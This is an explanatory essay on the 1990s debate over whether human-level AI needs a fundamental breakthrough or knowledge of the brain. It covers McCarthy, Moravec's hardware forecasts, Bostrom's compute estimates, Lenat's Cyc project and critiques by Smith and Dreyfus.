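# Does human-level artificial intelligence need a major breakthrough, and does it need an understanding of the brain?

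## What does the claim say?

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. Recent sources usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers have pursued it since the years after the Second World War, and for much of that time they have disagreed about what it would require. Some expected faster computers and many small improvements to be enough. Others believed a major idea was missing, and some of them thought it would have to come from learning how the brain works.

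In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) wrote that a few people expected to reach human-level AI by writing large numbers of programs of the current kind and assembling vast collections of facts. Most AI researchers, he wrote, believed that "new fundamental ideas are required", and so nobody could predict when it would be achieved. McCarthy (1998) had put an earlier version of the essay, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, into a public archive. He cites no survey to support the word "most", and he warns at the start that not all his opinions are consensus opinions among researchers. His claim is probably best read as a well-placed insider's impression.

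McCarthy argues that the date of human-level AI is unpredictable because the necessary ideas are missing. The dispute matters to forecasters because they can't chart progress toward ideas that nobody has had. Those who think computer speed is the obstacle can extend a chart of falling prices to estimate a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and expected a $1,000 machine to have the necessary power by about 2030.

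### Three claims in one

People usually state the breakthrough view in a single sentence, but it contains three claims:

(a) Work of the existing kind will not reach human level.

(b) What is missing is one large idea, or a few.

(c) Those ideas must come from understanding the brain.

A person can hold each of these claims without holding the next. Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought existing work was inadequate but didn't expect a grand idea to fix it. In *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, Minsky (1991) discussed the dispute between researchers who wrote rules for machines to reason with and researchers who trained networks on examples, and sided with neither. His colleague Patrick Winston, introducing the article, compared AI with electromagnetism, which Maxwell's equations unify. AI has nothing comparable,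 so in Minsky's view its builders should combine many different parts, each with its own justification.

McCarthy expected that human-level AI would need major new ideas. Moravec, his former student, recalls him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". But McCarthy did not think these ideas had to come from neuroscience. He described one line of research that studies human beings and imitates their psychology or physiology, and another that studies common-sense facts and the problems people face in achieving goals in the world. He saw the two as being in a race and thought both should eventually succeed, though both seemed to be progressing slowly.

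Someone can also think that AI must learn from the brain and still expect no breakthrough. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that steady work in neuroscience would supply enough knowledge in about fifteen years. Much later, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he described a route that relies on the brain even more. Researchers would slice a preserved brain thinly, photograph the slices through microscopes, reconstruct the wiring and run the result on a computer. He wrote that this would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Whether AI needs a breakthrough is therefore a separate question from whether it needs knowledge of the brain.

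### The existing kinds of work

Claim (a) depends on what "the existing kind" of work was. In the 1990s it was mostly one of two things.

Symbolic AI consists of programs that reason with facts and rules that people have written in a formal language. Using the rule that birds fly, a program might conclude that a particular bird flies, then withdraw the conclusion when given the fact that the bird is a penguin. In *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1991) described the aim of this work as finding basic elements and logical relations in the mind that mirror the basic objects and relations of the world. Symbolic AI's main commercial product was the expert system, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its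 limits, it did better than medical students and practising doctors. But its framework could not represent patients, doctors, hospitals, death, or events happening in time, although the specialists knew about all of these.

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Every connection has a strength, or weight, which multiplies the number passing through it. Training sets these weights, so programmers don't write the rules themselves. The standard training method, backpropagation, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts its weight accordingly.

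Suppose a network has one connection, with an input of 2 and a weight of 0.5. Its output is 1, but the right answer, or target, is 3. The error is E = ½(output − target)², and its slope with respect to the weight is (output − target) × input = (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The slope is negative, so a larger weight would give a smaller error. Moving the weight in the opposite direction to the slope, by a tenth of the slope's size, raises the weight to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and the output to 1.8, which is closer to 3. Useful networks have several layers, and a connection in an early layer affects the answer only through the later ones. Backpropagation therefore starts at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight. Training repeats the calculation and the adjustment over many examples.

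In 1998 Bostrom judged that the method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, because training times rose steeply. It also required someone to supply the right answer for every output. He added that it was known to be biologically unrealistic. The word "neural" is therefore poor evidence about claim (c), since a network can borrow the general idea of connected cells and still learn in a way that no brain does.

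### What would count as a breakthrough

McCarthy described the goal as programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans. Most of the difficulty is in covering the full range of human abilities. He thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers had managed to program. A machine could therefore have abilities that children develop only as teenagers and lack others that a two-year-old has, so superhuman skill at one task is weak evidence that a machine is near human level. In the lecture abstract *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he also complained that people were redefining AI to leave parts of the job to humans. MYCIN falls short of his goal, however good its diagnoses were, because its users had to supply the common sense.

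A breakthrough here means a new fundamental idea without which more work of the existing kind would not produce human-level AI. Incremental progress means advancing through many small improvements, more data, more knowledge or faster computers, with no single indispensable idea. People who expect incremental progress to be enough can still disagree about what drives it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson responded to Moravec's case for computer speed by pointing out that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, which faster processors do not supply.

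The definition of a breakthrough is hard to apply because people judge breakthroughs in at least three ways. Two of these, how new the idea is and how far performance jumps, can lead to different verdicts. IBM's Deep Blue set a landmark in performance when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but McCarthy thought it was much less of an advance in ideas. He wrote that chess programs substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding" and estimated that Deep Blue used many millions of times as much computation as a better method would need.

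McCarthy concluded from such cases that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. This rule has some merit, but it makes his position rather hard to refute. Under the rule, even reaching human level by brute computation would be a sign of missing understanding. Claim (a), however, is about whether existing work reaches human level at all, so an inefficient machine that did the full range of human intellectual work would refute it.

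In a 2008 postscript to his paper, Bostrom wrote that no major breakthrough appeared to have occurred yet. Backpropagation was already decades old by then, and it is the method used to train today's large language models, which are networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. One could say that backpropagation was the breakthrough, made before 1998 and underrated by Bostrom and nearly everyone else, or that it was an ordinary tool that became important only once computers were fast enough. Both accounts fit the same historical facts, so part of the disagreement about breakthroughs is about what deserves the credit.

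### What would count as understanding the brain

The phrase "understanding the brain" is also unclear. David Marr (1982), who studied vision, gave the most useful account of it. He argued that a machine that processes information has to be explained at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure.

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. Marr points out that, by a mathematical theorem, these conditions together define addition, so we can discover why the register adds without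 opening it.

A cash register can add using different procedures. It might use decimal numerals, adding the rightmost digits and carrying whenever the total exceeds 9, or binary numerals, which suit electronics better. Roman numerals would make addition much harder. The same procedure can also be carried out by different physical means, such as gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which ran a standard procedure that cannot lose. He concludes that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so a complete inventory of the gears could leave someone with little idea what the machine was for.

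The same division applies to nervous tissue. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, describe a group of brainstem cells that helps to steer the eyes. Recordings showed that the cells receive signals for the eye's velocity and send out signals for its position. Because an eye's position is its velocity added up over time, theorists inferred that the cells perform integration. How the cells do this is a question for the other two levels. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic in thinking the surroundings would always make the computation obvious.

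This changes what claim (c) requires. Bostrom wanted the middle level, meaning the brain's learning procedures and enough of its starting structure to imitate them, without a biologically realistic model. Copying a brain slice by slice mainly requires knowledge of the bottom level, in enormous detail. McCarthy hoped to find the top level by studying the world's problems rather than the brain. This was difficult because general intelligence has no equivalent of the shopper's rules about bills. He admitted that researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

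### The setting in the 1990s

The 1990s began after a boom in expert systems. Many of the systems had disappointed, and some of the companies behind them had gone bankrupt. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec says that AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and that many researchers in the 1990s used personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Falling budgets cancelled out falling prices, so the typical machine stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) for decades. It then reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997. Moravec was arguing that computing power was the main obstacle, and his figures describe the machines researchers could afford to run, which made up only part of what funders spent.

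In the 1990s neural networks were still small, and the decade's most famous machine, Deep Blue, made little use of them. It combined a general-purpose computer with 256 specialised chess evaluators, and Moravec estimated that its computing power for chess was equivalent to 3 million MIPS. Meanwhile, the U.S. Congress named the 1990s the "Decade of the Brain" in *Public Law 101-58* (1989). Bush (1990) proclaimed it in *Decade of the Brain, 1990-1999*, expressing hope for treatments for Alzheimer's disease, spinal cord injury and drug addiction, among other things. The proclamation does not mention artificial intelligence. At mid-decade, Goldstein (1994), in *Decade of the brain*, found that the science was spectacular but the increase in research resources was minimal.

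### Who stood where

Each combination of answers had a defender in the 1990s, though two of the four fit imperfectly. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, said that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines develop. He used the retina to estimate how much computing power would match a brain, but he did not think robots had to copy the brain's design. Bostrom expected neuroscience to provide what was needed without a major breakthrough, although his later postscripts suggest that he was watching for one. The physicist Roger Penrose is the hardest to place. McCarthy lists him among those who think computers are inherently unable to do what people do, and Bostrom reports Penrose's suggestion that the brain exploits quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. If that were right, builders of a human-level machine would need a fundamental discovery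 about the brain, and an ordinary computer might never be enough.

| | Brain knowledge needed | Brain knowledge not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough needed | Penrose: the brain may rely on quantum effects that ordinary computers lack | McCarthy: new fundamental ideas, which need not come from biology |
| Breakthrough not needed | Bostrom: steady neuroscience will reveal how the brain learns | Moravec: growing computer power sets the pace |

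## Why did some 1990s writers expect ordinary progress to be enough?

The writers who expected human-level AI without a breakthrough disagreed about what the field lacked. Moravec thought it was computing power. Douglas Lenat, who ran a long project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, thought it was knowledge, meaning the everyday facts that people never bother to state. Both men gave numbers in their forecasts, so the forecasts can be checked.

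### Moravec's case for hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI programs improve about as fast as their authors get faster computers. His best evidence came from computer vision, his own field. A program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow complicated grey patches at 10 MIPS, as cruise missiles did, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. He estimated that 1,000 MIPS would give a robot a coarse sense of the space around it, and that 10,000 MIPS would let it find objects in clutter, which vision programs on 10-MIPS machines could already do in about an hour.

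Programs that read printed text had followed a similar path. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, these programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec thought this would happen everywhere. People can write a small program by hand, but a large one has too many settings for them to adjust, so learning has to take over as machines become more powerful. This was also a partial answer to where the software for a human-level machine would come from.

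If Moravec was right, AI's poor record was weak evidence that ideas were missing. For three decades, AI programs had only about 1 MIPS of computing power, which he compared to an insect's brainpower, while computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. The power available to a single AI program then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. He pointed to the theorem-proving program EQP, which in 1996 ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years.

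### From the retina to the whole brain

To estimate how much power a human-level machine would need, Moravec looked for a piece of the nervous system whose job computers could already do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore comes to

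1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ ops.

This is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was assuming very efficient programs that would reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without imitating each one. Engineers had such programs for the retina, but Bostrom pointed out that nobody yet knew enough to write them for the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most high-level processing.

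Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated the machine at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, so a close match between the two seemed to support the estimate. This is a weak check because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If it were one-thousandth, the same match would imply that the brain runs at 3 billion MIPS.

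Bostrom set an upper bound by counting signals between neurons. He took 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 connections (synapses), each carrying 100 signals a second, with about 5 bits of information in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ ops. He thought the true requirement might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise. Moravec's 10¹⁴ served as his lower figure.

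The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. To find how long it would take for a machine to reach a given speed, one divides that speed by 1.5 × 10¹², works out how many doublings the ratio represents, and multiplies by the doubling time. For Moravec's figure, the ratio is about 67, or just over six doublings.

| Speed needed (ops) | Doublings | If speed doubles every 12 months | If speed doubles every 18 months |
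|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6.1 | early 2004 | early 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, rounded) | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, unrounded) | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 |

Bostrom's published dates were 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure, and 2015 or 2024 for the upper one, which fit the unrounded number.

Moravec cared less about supercomputers because he didn't think anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-level machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The 500 MIPS available to AI programs in 1998 was between 17 and 18 doublings short of his target, so computers would reach it in about 2015 if speed doubled every year, or 2024 if it doubled every 18 months.

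### The objections

In a comment the journal published on Moravec's paper, Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the most powerful machine available to any researcher, Moravec had to show that the best machines had gained no power for thirty years either. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, parallel computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

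On a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer. He also estimated that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the rest would put those sites about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic this would still be a gain, because a hundredfold concentration followed by a tenfold cut leaves each remaining site with ten times the computing power.

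Moravec then put his intuition into a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer costing $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves annually, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They need a million times more computing power, or about 20 doublings, so they succeed in year 20. If ten researchers share the same hardware budget, each has a hundred times the power, and their machines are powerful enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries, he wrote, depend on luck, which requires enough attempts.

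This is a large concession, because it means AI needs many discoveries as well as hardware, and the model doesn't estimate how many. Hanson made this point and asked how many trials would be needed and what each would cost. Moravec could still deny that any single discovery was indispensable. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and engineers had already made much of the same progress, so he thought a feasible amount of trial and error would be enough.

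Hanson also objected that many AI researchers were working on problems limited by a lack of knowledge. This counted against Moravec's choice of examples too, because chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting were the fields those researchers had avoided as too dependent on fast computers. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether anyone would acquire the knowledge as fast as the hardware, Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous machines. He insisted that under current conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI", but he never really explained why the knowledge should arrive on the same schedule.

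Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who commented alongside Hanson, made a related complaint. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but had achieved little. Duch thought that machines needed the right structure as well as speed, and that nobody had settled how they should represent time, space or common sense. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, whereas he estimated that AI's computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks scale is unimportant, but it doesn't answer Duch's claim that scale isn't enough.

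Anders Sandberg, another commentator, doubted that the retina could represent the whole brain, because it is thin and highly optimised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also objected to comparing volumes. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's total was probably too small. This seems backwards, since a smaller ratio would give a smaller total. His separate estimate does support a higher total. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns with 10¹⁴ links between them, each carrying 100 signals a second, and got 10¹⁰ MIPS, or 10¹⁶ ops. Moravec defended volume as the better guide, because one neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens with few. He admitted that the retina might do either more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

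Paul Hughes thought that microtubules, which interested Penrose, might increase the computing power required at least a hundredfold. Moravec reasonably replied that he had measured what a whole retina accomplishes, so his figure already included whatever happens inside its cells, unless the retina produces results that nobody suspects.

### How the hardware case held up

Supercomputers reached the predicted speeds on schedule. When Bostrom checked in October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, within the range of dates he had predicted for Moravec's figure. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test, Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018 and Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in June 2020. Both dates fall within the ranges in the table. Between December 1997 and June 2020, the top speed doubled about every 15 months.

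Moravec's forecast for an affordable machine is nearly on schedule too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. This comparison makes his forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was, because a graphics card reaches that speed only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once, and Moravec was describing general-purpose computers.

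Researchers still don't know how much computation the brain does. In 2005 Bostrom reported an estimate, based on the early stages of hearing, that also came to 10¹⁴ operations a second. He calculated that simulating the brain in the detail planned by the Swiss Blue Brain project would take about 2 × 10¹⁹. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and that there was a less than 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Moravec's figure still looks plausible given how widely these estimates vary.

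Blue Gene/L did not lead to human-level AI, which counts against anyone who thought raw speed would be enough. It counts less against Moravec, who had predicted that the largest machines would go to physicists and weapons laboratories and that AI researchers would have to wait for cheaper ones.

Moravec used selected examples to argue that performance follows hardware. Later research on scaling laws, which relate a neural network's errors to its size and the computing power and data used to train it, gives his claim much stronger support than those examples did, at least for neural networks. He was also right about how the training would work. He imagined big computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, processing large training sets and copying the results into many smaller machines. Companies now train language models in large data centres and run copies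 of the finished model elsewhere.

The assumption that software would follow the hardware is the weakest part of the case. Moravec expected it to come from a commercial robot industry, with robots gaining abilities in roughly the order that vertebrates evolved them. He hoped for robots as competent as lizards by 2010. But the programs that have since covered the widest range of intellectual work learned mainly from text and needed no robot body. He also told the commentators that an AI project on a supercomputer would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody saw enough use in it to pay, though he wondered whether Microsoft might one day give its researchers far more computing power. Good software did eventually arrive, but we can't tell from the hardware record whether it came through the ordinary trial and error he expected or through a breakthrough.

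### Lenat's case for knowledge

Lenat thought AI already had most of the ideas it needed. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, longer version 1991), he and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford proposed that intelligence needs no "sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure". A control structure is the part of a program that decides what to do next. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that knowing when to use each was just more knowledge that somebody could write down.

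Their favourite evidence was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one formula, C₂₀H₄₃N, there were 42,867,912 arrangements of atoms to consider. Rules about how many bonds each kind of atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading one type of measurement, the mass spectrum, cut it to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry cut it to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting a second type, nuclear magnetic resonance, left one structure. A computer 43 million times as fast could have searched the original list, but the chemists' knowledge made that search unnecessary.

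The two authors expected little from faster machines. In many problems the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. If there are ten choices each time, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, where enough speed might solve the problem. Deep Blue fitted that exception ten years later, which is a reason not to generalise from chess as freely as Moravec did.

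Like MYCIN, Dendral had no knowledge outside its subject to fall back on. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. To fix this, they proposed giving programs the general knowledge that almost everyone shares. They didn't think a program could learn this from scratch, because learning depends on what one already knows. Lenat had written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that searched for new concepts and rules on their own. Both eventually stagnated, and he blamed this on how little knowledge they had started with.

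The plan therefore had three stages. First, people would enter a large amount of common knowledge by hand. Second, once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. Third, when it had caught up with human knowledge, it would have to do its own research. The first two stages might take a decade each and would end with a system of human-level breadth and depth.

For the first stage they estimated under a million frames, a frame being a structured record about one concept. One calculation multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. Another, from Minsky, assumed that a person forms four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours they gave for the first 21 years of life. They expected the work to take about two person-centuries, $50 million and ten years. These are guesses, and the agreement between the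 two counts is less impressive than it looks. Nobody knew how many frames an article needs or how many memories a child stores in an hour. They were fairly candid about this, claiming overwhelming evidence that programs need specific knowledge but only a "moderate basis" for the three-stage plan.

### What happened to Cyc

Lenat had already begun the first stage in 1984, in a project called Cyc. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, justified the project by arguing that machine learning and language understanding had trouble scaling up because they lacked a large store of knowledge about the real world. Lenat's staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking more for what each writer had assumed the reader already knew than for the facts in the article. For example, if a factory uses coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the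 metal.

Halfway through the CYC project, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that it might finish within five more years. Five years later, Lenat (1995) reported that the team had spent a person-century and entered about a million statements by hand, using roughly 100,000 basic concepts. One statement was that if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is peanut butter, but if you cut a table in half, neither half is a table.

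Cyc is one of the clearest examples of incremental progress in AI. Most of the difficulties Lenat's team faced were practical. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, but this isn't true in an operating theatre or in total darkness. The team eventually assigned every statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. At first they also gave each statement a number for how certain it was, but they dropped this because nobody knew the right numbers, and having dozens of people invent them for hundreds of thousands of rules would have made the system unmanageable. Instead, Cyc treated statements as true by default and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion. For old puzzles such as time and causality, the team wrote several partial theories that together covered the common cases.

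Some prototype applications of Cyc were working by 1995. One checked personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees who were listed as hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a company called Lucid that was selling Cyc's abilities. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would take a doctor's question in ordinary English, find suitable patients for a study and show the reasoning behind each choice. The CIA and Goldman Sachs had also sought help from the Cyc project, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. In the same article, Lenat's former colleague Ramanathan Guha credits the project with lasting techniques for handling context and reasoning at scale.

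Cyc did not become a human-level machine. It held about 25 million rules by the time Lenat died in August 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, a history based on archives, puts the final size at about 30 million statements and the cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years, four times the money and ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted. Liu judges that the project failed, and that its publicly known commercial work used standard methods that other companies also sold. The conclusion that Cyc failed rests partly on an absence of evidence, since its owners kept much of the work private, but a system that could teach itself by reading would have been hard to overlook for thirty years.

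The failure came after the hand-entry stage. By 1995 the million statements had been entered with about half the predicted labour, and Lenat expected reading and learning to take over soon. It's unclear whether Cyc was then large enough by his own standard, because the plan had counted frames and he now counted statements and concepts. He dismissed the exact totals as a red herring. Nobody could therefore measure whether Cyc had reached the threshold, so whenever learning failed to take over, the team could conclude that Cyc needed more facts.

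Lenat was right that a general machine needs an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge, but wrong to think that people had to write it down first. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum listed things that would make AI easy if only the world were simpler, and one was "If only our neural net were big enough." In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what "they" means in some sentences. If the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, a reader knows that "they" means the police. If the police arrested them because "they" advocated violence, it means the demonstrators. Large language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now usually get such questions right.

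## Why did others in the 1990s think new ideas were needed?

McCarthy agreed with Lenat that programs lacked common sense, but he didn't think people could supply it by entering more facts of the same kind. He believed nobody yet knew how a machine should represent such knowledge or work out which parts mattered. By 1974 he already thought that AI almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that faster computers alone would not yet bring large advances.

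McCarthy held this view even as computers improved. In 2007 he wrote that the machines of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. If he meant the machines AI researchers were using in the 1970s, he thought a hundred-millionth of the power Moravec considered necessary would be enough. He gave no calculation to support this.

McCarthy's comments on games give some idea of how reliable his diagnoses were. In 1974 he guessed that the next big improvement in chess programs would come from recognising general patterns in parts of a position, but they improved mostly by searching more positions. He did better with the board game Go. He thought Go programs played badly because they couldn't divide the board into smaller areas, analyse each one, and then consider how the areas affect each other, as people do. The methods that had worked for chess did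 turn out to be inadequate for Go. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks trained on millions of positions. The networks may have learned something like the mechanism McCarthy described, but their designers didn't have to understand it first.

### What McCarthy thought was missing

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, an essay from the late 1990s, McCarthy argued that almost all AI programs worked in "bounded informatic situations", where a person has decided in advance what to take into account. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path with Newton's laws ignores the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, the astronomer has to write a new theory, because the old one can't take it into account. McCarthy thought that people mostly don't work in such situations, because in everyday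 life nobody has listed what might be relevant.

He illustrated this with a physics exam question about how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants the student to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. The grader has to judge all of these answers and can't prepare by listing the relevant facts beforehand.

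Even the physics depends on ordinary knowledge. An object falls ½ × g × t² metres in t seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, so a three-second fall gives a height of about 44 metres. But to use the formula, a program also needs the facts that buildings have roofs, that a person can get onto a roof, and that a barometer dropped from the edge will reach the street.

McCarthy listed several abilities that a machine would need to cope with this. One was to assume that things are normal unless there is evidence otherwise. For example, a travel agent doesn't remind customers to wear clothes on the plane, although an airline would turn away anyone who didn't. Another was to reason with concepts without exact boundaries. Nobody can say precisely which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but it is still true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. A machine would also have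 to move between contexts and observe its own thinking.

McCarthy called the ability to accept a new fact without starting again "elaboration tolerance". His test case was an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A person who understands the puzzle can quickly adapt when told that one missionary can walk on water, but a program written for the original puzzle usually needs a programmer to change it. McCarthy worked through about 25 such variations.

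He thought the largest gap was in heuristics, the rules of thumb a reasoner uses to decide where to look for an answer. He believed the enormous speed of computers hid how bad their heuristics were. In 1959 he had proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which people would improve by telling it things, including how to search. Almost forty years later, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else had been able to start on the part about how to search.

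These are separate problems, and McCarthy did not claim that one idea would solve them all. He also thought any approach would face them, including those that didn't use logic. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) said that more of the same would not produce human-level AI, giving as examples a thousandfold increase in computer speed, more Cyc statements and bigger neural nets. He said human-level AI might take 5 years or 500, and that his own ideas were most likely not enough.

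McCarthy's dismissal of bigger neural nets looks doubtful today. People can add a new fact to a problem in plain English, and a large language model will often take it into account without anyone redesigning the program. These models can also suggest all those uses for a barometer, but that is weak evidence because the problem is famous and appears in the text they learn from. But researchers have also changed how neural nets are built and trained since 2004, as well as making them bigger, so McCarthy could have said that some of the new ideas he thought were needed had arrived.

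In the same slides, he made a concession that considerably weakens his case. He wrote that if the logical approach succeeded, people would understand how to represent the information a machine needs to achieve its goals, but that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human level without anyone having that understanding. His list of abilities is still a good description of what a machine has to do, but it doesn't follow that people have to work out how it would do those things before they can build one.

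### Four other diagnoses

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they had jumped from broad hunches about intelligence to engineering plans, skipping the hard questions about what it is for a program to mean something or to reason. He thought the meaning of a statement depends partly on how a system uses it and on the system's own situation. For example, "the shop closes in ten minutes" is useful only to someone who knows the current time and how far away the shop is. A machine that has to act must work out such facts for itself instead of leaving them to a reader, as an encyclopedia can.

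Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded AI as an experimental science and expected to discover such problems by building things. Smith wanted at least some of the theory worked out first. Large language models are some evidence against his view, because their builders never settled his questions about meaning. A defender of Smith could answer that the models' words get their meaning from the people who wrote the text and the people who read the answers.

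Dreyfus made a more radical objection in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), an updated edition of his 1972 book. He argued that common sense is mostly skill, and that it only looks like a collection of facts when someone tries to write it down. A program with millions of facts could use rules to find the few that matter at the moment, but it would then need further rules to decide which of those rules applied, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, and so already see a situation in terms of what matters to them.

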